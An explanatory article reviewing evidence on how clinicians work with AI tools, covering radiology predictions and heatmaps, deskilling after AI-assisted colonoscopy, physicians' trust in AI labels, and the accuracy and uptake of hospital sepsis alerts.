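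The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of errors. The researchers assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing, and inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This division would make fewer costly errors than sending every X-ray to a radiologist, and would save about $4.90 in reading time per case.

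The result would be quite different for radiologists who followed the Bayesian benchmark. They should see the prediction in most of the cases they handle. The AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, because the radiologists would reach the same decision as the AI in those cases. The calculation is therefore an argument against showing these predictions to radiologists who use them as the participants did, and that argument would be weaker if training could correct their mistakes.

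It is also not yet a workable hospital policy. The calculation deals with one condition at a time, but a chest X-ray can show several, so somebody still has to look for the others after the AI has ruled out an opacity. Radiologists who know they receive only the uncertain cases may read them differently. The balance between radiologist and AI also depends on the system, in this case one published in 2019.

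Radiologists might learn to use AI better with practice, which a short experiment would miss. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

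This is a large change in behaviour, but greater agreement doesn't mean the radiologists' judgement improved. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have begun checking it less carefully. Patient mortality did not change. Radiologists also still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the positive findings and others accepting nearly all of them.

### Biased predictions with and without heatmaps

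Explaining a prediction might help clinicians decide how much weight to give it. For images, the explanation is often a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the prediction. A clinician can look again at a suspicious patch of lung if the heatmap highlights it, and she has a reason to reject the prediction if the highlighted area is irrelevant.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help when the AI is systematically biased, meaning it makes the same kind of mistake for a whole group of patients. They surveyed clinicians online in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each vignette described a patient in hospital with acute respiratory failure and included a chest X-ray, examination findings and laboratory results. The clinicians judged how likely the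 cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

Reports differ on the number of participants. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572, whereas *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, on Drugs.com, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 457 clinicians, 231 to predictions without heatmaps and 226 to predictions with them. The lower figure is better for judging the results because it counts the clinicians in the two groups the researchers compared.

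Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it, three using predictions from a standard model and three using predictions from a biased one. MDedge reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and that the standard model without heatmaps raised this by 2.9 percentage points, to about 76%. With heatmaps the gain was 4.4 points, to about 77%, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The extra 1.5 points may well be chance, since the groups with and without heatmaps consisted of different clinicians.

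Biased predictions reduced accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and heatmaps did not prevent the drop. At these rates, and without heatmaps, biased predictions for about one patient in five would be enough to cancel the benefit of good predictions for the other four.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan, where Jabbour works, describes a biased model that used low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The heatmaps highlighted this kind of feature, so they did contain the necessary warning. But a heatmap only shows which part of the image the model used. The clinician still has to work out what the model found there and whether it has anything to do with the disease. This is particularly hard on a chest X-ray because the ribs lie across the lungs, so colour over bone can easily look like colour over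 lung. The survey did not test which step the clinicians missed. Jabbour concluded that clinicians need explanations of why a model makes a decision, in a form they can understand.

The large drop in performance from biased advice is convincing because the same clinicians had done much better without it. But each clinician saw only three biased predictions. Clinicians who used such a model for months might notice that it was repeatedly wrong about the oldest patients, but they might equally never find out if nobody told them the final diagnoses.

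### Experiments in which explanations helped

Later experiments have produced mixed results, partly because they test different things. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The neurosurgeons always worked through the three conditions in this order, so even the last 0.8 points might have come from seeing the scans again.

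Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, found that explanations helped, but they showed participants only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, any explanation that makes people more willing to agree will raise accuracy, even if it would make them just as willing to accept a mistake. The experiment is therefore evidence that explanations can reduce under-reliance, but it did not test whether they increase over-reliance. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing explanations with AI errors too.

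In another experiment that the 2026 review describes, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. The group that saw counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, scored higher than the other two on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings don't show that the explanations would help clinicians, because the participants were not experts and more trust is useful only if the AI's advice is reliable.

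Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. Clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations, and those who were also given explanations did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. Explanations can therefore help, although heatmaps did not produce this kind of improvement for Jabbour's clinicians. The type of explanation and the task probably both matter.

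Strong and colleagues counted 53 studies on explanations or ways of showing the AI's uncertainty. In 38 of them, visual or case-based explanations made the output easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that the format mattered, because some explanations added to clinicians' mental workload or made the AI seem more certain than it was, which led clinicians to rely on it too much. Some studies found both. Training in reading the explanations and uncertainty figures was associated with better performance and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. Adding heatmaps without such training is probably the least effective way for a hospital to use explanations.

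### Pooled evidence on clinicians working with AI

Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Most of the evidence concerned diagnosis. Among 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, 76 reported positive results, so Agarwal's finding of no benefit on average looks unusual.

The 76 positive studies are weaker evidence than they appear. Strong and colleagues did not assess each study's risk of bias, and they say the literature probably over-represents positive findings. A study could also count as positive because clinicians worked faster or liked the system. Many of the experiments took place under controlled conditions and did not follow patients after the diagnosis. Agarwal's experiment did not follow patients either, but it had more participants and a stricter benchmark than most experiments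 of its kind.

Complementarity is a higher standard than outperforming an unaided clinician, because the clinician with AI must also outperform the AI alone. Of 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone, so the other 31 could not test for complementarity. The radiologists in Agarwal's study would not have met this standard, since most were less accurate than the AI and seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy.

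Complementarity seems to be uncommon in studies that make the full comparison, as Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 after analysing 52 clinical studies. In Strong and colleagues' summary, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the effect varies with the clinician's expertise and with how the work is divided. Results for LLMs are similar so far. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using LLMs and found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform the AI alone. It describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

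Few studies measured the behaviour that might explain these results. Of the 140 studies in Strong's review, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those used questionnaires or similar self-reports. Seventeen observed what clinicians did with the advice, for example by recording overrides, and six checked whether clinicians' trust matched the system's accuracy.

Clinicians and AI can still complement each other if combining their answers isn't left to the clinician's own judgement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that the most accurate diagnoses came from pooling the answers of several people and several AI systems. People and AI made different kinds of mistakes, so one could often make up for the other's error. The researchers tested this only on written vignettes, and a hospital using this approach would need several clinicians for each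 case.

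## Colonoscopy: what repeated use of AI does to skill and learning

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are harmless, but a type called adenomas can turn into cancer over several years, so the doctor removes any she finds. She can miss one because she overlooks it on the screen or because the camera never points at it.

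Computer-aided detection software analyses the video during the examination and puts a box round anything that looks like a polyp. This can help a doctor notice a polyp they would have overlooked on the screen, but the software cannot detect polyps in parts of the bowel that the doctor has not brought into view.

The usual measure of how well doctors search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, but the rate also depends on who the patients are. For example, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 36% among patients aged 60 or over and 15% among younger ones.

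The software raises adenoma detection in most trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. The benefit to patients is less clear. In one trial that Sánchez describes, most of the additional adenomas were smaller than 10 mm, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless. Zhou's hospital tried the software for three months, found no improvement, and stopped using it.

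### The fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń and colleagues instead asked how well doctors search without the software once they are used to it. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors therefore still did some colonoscopies without AI, and the researchers compared these with the ones the same doctors had done in the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

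The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction of AI and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If they were missing more adenomas, these may have been mostly the less dangerous ones, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

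### Whether the doctors had lost skill

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the introduction of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, some done with AI and some without. The doctors' total workload may not have risen much, since they were no longer doing the screening examinations. But patients who had been waiting longer could have been less likely to have adenomas.

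Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and for whether they were over 60, which made almost no difference to the result. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou points out that the study also lacked withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent looking as they drew the camera back. These times matter because a doctor who hurries will find fewer adenomas, regardless of skill.

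Colonoscopies with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before the software arrived. A change in the patients would easily explain the drop from 28.4% to 25.3%, because it would reduce detection with and without AI. Lost skill could explain it too if the doctors had also begun to inspect the bowel less thoroughly, since the software can't mark what the camera doesn't show. The drop could also be due to chance.

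The fall was very uneven across centres. The table's rates for the period after AI was introduced are calculated from the totals that Budzyń and colleagues give for each centre.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, software off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. This could explain why the falls differed so much, but it explains the overall fall less well, since nobody had picked these centres for their high rates.

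The doctors' experience makes the result harder to interpret. On average they had been practising for almost 28 years, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such doctors would be unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But that much experience also makes it hard to believe that using AI on some days for a few months did much damage to skills built up over decades.

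If the software did cause the fall, a change in effort or habit seems more likely. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled less over colonoscopy videos when the software was on. The experiment did not test whether this continued once the software was off.

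In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation. They argue that doctors who can count on the software may put less effort into spotting polyps and more into other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They say the Polish study shows this is already happening, but the study didn't measure what the doctors paid attention to, so it can't support that claim. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the claim, is that hospitals should track detection with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off.

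Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that better trials must establish whether the effect is real. They also repeated a warning that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, randomised trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. Zhou thinks this is hard to judge without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used the software.

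### A Norwegian trial with a different result

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The study counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

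| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced doctors did about equally well in all three phases. The margin of error runs from a fall to roughly 23% up to a rise to roughly 31%, so the result does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. But a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is hard to reconcile with this result.

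The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. This would be reassuring about doctors' underlying ability, but less so for hospitals that plan to keep using AI and may sometimes have to work without it. The software also came from different companies, and the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from theirs, so they may never have come to depend on it.

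A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline after the software's introduction. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls the finding a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

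### Trainees and skills they may never learn

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of abilities that clinicians already have. A trainee who always works with AI may instead never learn to find polyps without it. A before-and-after comparison of experienced doctors can't detect this problem. A few weeks of practice without the software might restore an expert's old habits, but might not be enough for a trainee who is learning the skills for the first time.

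Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, fear that trainees will wait for the software to mark polyps and never develop a systematic way of searching for them. They recommend regular sessions without AI and separate teaching on serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas and are harder to spot. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that trainees matter but say that evidence about them is scarce.

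The closest available test comes from the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial. They found more polyps with the software, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep this advantage after it was removed. The 36.3% in the table suggests that they kept some of it, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and doctors found fewer polyps in patients with that disease. After adjustment for such differences, the doctors did no better than at the start.

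The doctors had therefore not learned to find more polyps by watching the software, but they had not become worse either. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the result is imprecise. The study also had no comparison group of similar doctors who trained without AI for the same period. By the last phase, the doctors had on average about 17 months more practice than in the first, and they might have improved if they had not used the software. However, earlier research that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies.

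All seven doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. The trial therefore provides no evidence about doctors who use AI from their first colonoscopy, who are probably the most at risk of never learning to search without it.

Many clinicians worry about losing skills, and researchers have begun to survey them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* is an international survey of how lung specialists perceive the risk. Such surveys may help hospitals decide what training staff would accept. But they record only opinions, so they can't show whether anyone's skills have declined, because a doctor who has stopped noticing certain polyps can't tell this from her own impressions.

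### Whether doctors learn from patients' recovery

Repeated use could also make clinicians better at working with AI, if they find out what happened to their patients and learn when the system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments, the first with 105 physicians and the second with 118.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

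The correct rating was the difference that the drug made to the chance of recovery:

Effectiveness = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, 70% of both groups recovered, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
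|---|---|---|
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and at the end they still believed that the drug worked better in the patients labelled highly sensitive. In both experiments, they rated its effectiveness about 20 points higher for these patients than for the others. In the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, somewhat above neutral. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely their treatment decisions followed the labels.

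Physicians who followed the labels also saw less evidence that the labels were wrong. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, and about 16 of those 23 recovered. That left only six or seven untreated patients, too few to show clearly that people recovered just as often without the drug.

Lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. Among the patients labelled low-sensitivity, the average physician treated about 11 and left 19 untreated. This is a reasonable basis for comparison, yet the physicians still rated the useless drug 47. They may have focused on how often treated patients recovered and largely ignored the untreated ones. The ratings for the highly sensitive group, close to 70 in both experiments, fit this explanation.

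The physicians in the second experiment therefore made two mistakes, and only one can clearly be attributed to the AI. Its labels explain why they rated the drug differently in the two groups. But they may have overrated the drug even without labels, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and the experiment had no unlabeled group to show how much. The researchers also did not compare AI labels with a human expert's, so physicians might have trusted a colleague's classification just as much.

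The task was also very unlike medical practice. The physicians, recruited through an online survey platform, had no medical history, test results or knowledge of the disease to check the label against. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI at first may have been sensible in this situation. In practice, doctors can usually draw on other information, and those with research training might be quicker to test a classification against results. The experiments are good evidence that seeing outcomes does not automatically correct a doctor's trust in a system, but they can't show how often that trust goes uncorrected with real patients.

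In one respect, the experiments made learning easier than it is in a clinic, because the physicians immediately learned the outcome of every decision, including what happened to patients they had not treated. A doctor who misses an adenoma normally finds out only if a later colonoscopy detects it or the patient develops cancer. Software can supply some feedback, and evidence from clinics in Nairobi suggests this may improve practice, but a polyp detector can't alert the doctor to a polyp it has also missed.

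## Sepsis alerts: why hospital staff act on some warnings and ignore others

A sepsis alert often reaches a doctor or nurse who is busy with another patient, whereas polyp-detection software marks a screen the doctor is already watching. Sepsis is an abnormal response to infection that can make organs fail. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, put US adult cases at over 1.7 million a year and call sepsis the leading cause of death in hospitals.

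Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and with drugs called vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. Patients who get fluids and antibiotics promptly are less likely to die, but the condition can be hard to recognise in time. No single test confirms it, and *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) notes that experts reviewing the same patient records often disagree about who has it.

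### From patient records to an alert

Older sepsis alerts follow fixed rules. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one at a 285-bed US hospital, where a message popped up whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for organ dysfunction. A prediction model learns from past patients which combinations of age, vital signs, laboratory results and other data tend to come before sepsis. It recalculates each patient's risk as new data arrive and alerts staff when the risk passes a chosen threshold.

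The best-known example of a sepsis alert system is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released it in 2018 and revised it in 2022. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes.

### How many patients staff must check

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the revised version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold at each health system so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

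At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the visits involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 visits, the model would therefore flag about 25 of the 41 sepsis cases. Its specificity was 83%, so it would also flag 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or about 163. Staff would have to check 188 patients to find 25 cases, which is between seven and eight patients for each case. The general formula is:

Patients checked per true case = 1 + [(1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)] ÷ (sensitivity × base rate)

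This equals 1 divided by the positive predictive value. If sepsis were twice as common at Michigan and the model equally accurate, staff would check only about four patients per case. The hospital could also raise the threshold. Suppose this increased specificity to 93% but cut sensitivity to 40%. Staff would check about five patients per case, but the model would miss 25 of the 41 cases instead of 16.

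| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients checked per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Alerts per case that begins within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis but not the heaviest alert burden, because the model was better there at recognising patients without sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the model works best on infections that patients already have when they arrive at hospital, and less well on the complicated cases that specialist centres treat. The thresholds also varied a good deal between hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more cases.

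The last row is much higher than the one above it because it counts every score over the threshold as a separate alert, and counts an alert as correct only if sepsis begins within 12 hours. A patient whose score stays high all day can produce 96 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would remove many of these, but most of the rest would still be wrong.

### Alerts that follow the doctor's own suspicion

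The first version of the model performed much worse. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. These figures imply that it flagged nearly one stay in five and an alert raised the probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%.

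Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the disagreement to the definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise to show when a patient's sepsis began. Timing matters because an alert is of little use once treatment has started.

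Later research showed that the model's accuracy depended on timing. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 63% of the time before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, since the commentary also says the model missed two-thirds of cases, and an AUC of 53% would be barely better than guessing.

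One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics could therefore raise the patient's score and trigger an alert about something she was already treating. Her agreement with that alert would not show that she had relied on it.

The revised version seems to depend less on what doctors have already done. At the four health systems, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the revised version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before such an order, depending on the health system.

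These results may still somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers could identify sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could be counted as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. The study did not measure whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the revised model and more than 100 still had the original.

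### Alert fatigue and override rates

Alert fatigue can lead staff to dismiss correct alerts along with false ones. An earlier sepsis pop-up at Duke University Hospital appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Sendak and colleagues report that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes another large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

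Neither figure is enough to establish alert fatigue, because even careful staff will dismiss most alerts from a system that is usually wrong. Dismissing repeat alerts about a patient also does no harm if someone has dealt with the first. To detect fatigue, a hospital would need to compare how staff respond to correct and false alerts, or follow the same staff over time to see whether they start missing cases they would once have caught.

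Staff may also have to act on an alert before a doctor has assessed it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert for an elderly woman who had just arrived by ambulance with very low blood pressure. In response, the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to take the woman to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart received the alert as an instruction from the nurse in charge, which is harder to dismiss than a pop-up.

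### The nurses who relay alerts at Duke

After its experience with the pop-up, Duke put a nurse between the software and the doctor. Its new system, Sepsis Watch, calculates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour and shows those above 60% as red cards on a tablet. At this threshold, one red card in five is correct. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team reads the patient's chart and phones the senior emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat for sepsis. If so, the nurse tracks the treatment until staff have completed every step. Duke's clinicians had asked for this tracking because they believed that most failures came from poor follow-up after someone had recognised sepsis.

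Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses thought the system was accurate, but the doctors trusted it less. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, the same problem as with Epic's first model. Another had sent two patients to intensive care without receiving a call about either. Doctors also found the calls disruptive, especially when they contained no new information. Some nurses thought doctors rejected warnings about patients who looked stable because the doctors did not understand that the system was predicting a later decline.

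The nurses found ways to make doctors more receptive to their calls. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided phoning just before a shift change and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They also mentioned details from the chart to show that they had reviewed the case themselves. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this "repair" work because the nurses had to mend working relations with doctors that the system had disrupted. A nurse in another part of the hospital was now phoning a senior doctor about a diagnosis the doctor had not made. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue this work, although the technology depends on it.

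Using nurses as intermediaries had drawbacks too. Some nurses waited for more test results before phoning, which lost some of the time gained by the early warning. Doctors asked them to explain the scores, which they could not do because the software gives no reasons. One nurse told Sandhu that she did not argue with doctors who were not worried about sepsis, because they had seen the patient and she had not. Her deference is understandable, but a doctor who wrongly dismisses a warning may then not hear a second opinion.

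Some doctors said that even when they did not believe an alert they were called about, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. A log that recorded only whether they accepted the alert would not show this effect. These are the doctors' own accounts, though, and four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop the programme. Duke later stopped requiring the calls least likely to be useful, which were those about patients for whom the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

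### Following part of the advice

Partial acceptance is even more common when the software recommends a treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for four past sepsis patients, one without AI and three with it. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model that groups patients by their condition and searches past records for the doses of fluids and vasopressors that led to the best survival. Nobody knows what the best treatment for each patient would have been, so the study could measure whether clinicians agreed with the AI but not whether they relied on it appropriately.

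The clinicians chose whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged each of the two treatments. They matched the AI on both in about 42% of the decisions they made with its advice. But without seeing the advice, they matched it 33% of the time anyway, so it seems to have changed few decisions completely. The researchers sorted the clinicians by what they said as they worked:

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
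|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted some parts and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it fully when unsure, otherwise rejected it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

One of the clinicians who negotiated accepted that a patient might need a vasopressor, but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another was happy to let the AI choose the exact dose once they agreed with the treatment. Clinicians were more willing to follow unexpected advice when the patient seemed fairly stable. They often rejected it when it conflicted with guidelines, for example by recommending vasopressors before fluids. They also often rejected doses that seemed absurd, such as 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

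Clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it explained its recommendations, but they did not agree with it more often. Every participant saw the plain recommendation first and the explanations later, so some of the higher ratings may reflect greater familiarity with the system. The researchers chose patients for whom the AI disagreed with usual practice, so clinicians would probably agree with it more often in ordinary work.

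Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a check of how the circulation responds to raising the patient's legs. These tests could settle a disagreement with the AI, which has no access to their results. A clinician who rejects the AI's advice after such a test may therefore be using the AI well.

### Whether prompt responses save lives

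The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, has the most encouraging results from a large deployment. In a 2022 study, Adams and colleagues followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or about one fewer death for every 30 patients, when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* describes a companion study by Henry and colleagues, in which antibiotics came 1.85 hours sooner.

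The comparison was not randomized. Clinicians decided which alerts to act on quickly, and they may have responded fastest to patients with typical symptoms, who were also easier to treat. Slow responses may also reflect an overstretched ward where other care is late too. The bias could run the other way if the patients who looked sickest got the fastest response, because they were more likely to die whatever the staff did. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

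Even if acting promptly did save lives, the comparison would not show how many the alert saved, because some of the doctors who responded within three hours would have recognised sepsis just as quickly without it. Measuring the alert's effect requires a comparison with similar patients whose doctors did not receive one.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of the system's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that the system also differs from Epic's model in its training data and support from hospitals. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that clinicians accepted the system partly because it helped them coordinate care and was easy to ignore. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment that varied the alert's design.

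### Randomized trials and the design of alerts

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes two randomized trials of sepsis alerts in hospitals.

| | US emergency department | Thai hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis (alert, usual care) | 285, 313 | 256, 318 |
| Median time to antibiotics with the alert | 2.3 hours | 46 minutes |
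| Median time with usual care | 3.0 hours | 50 minutes |

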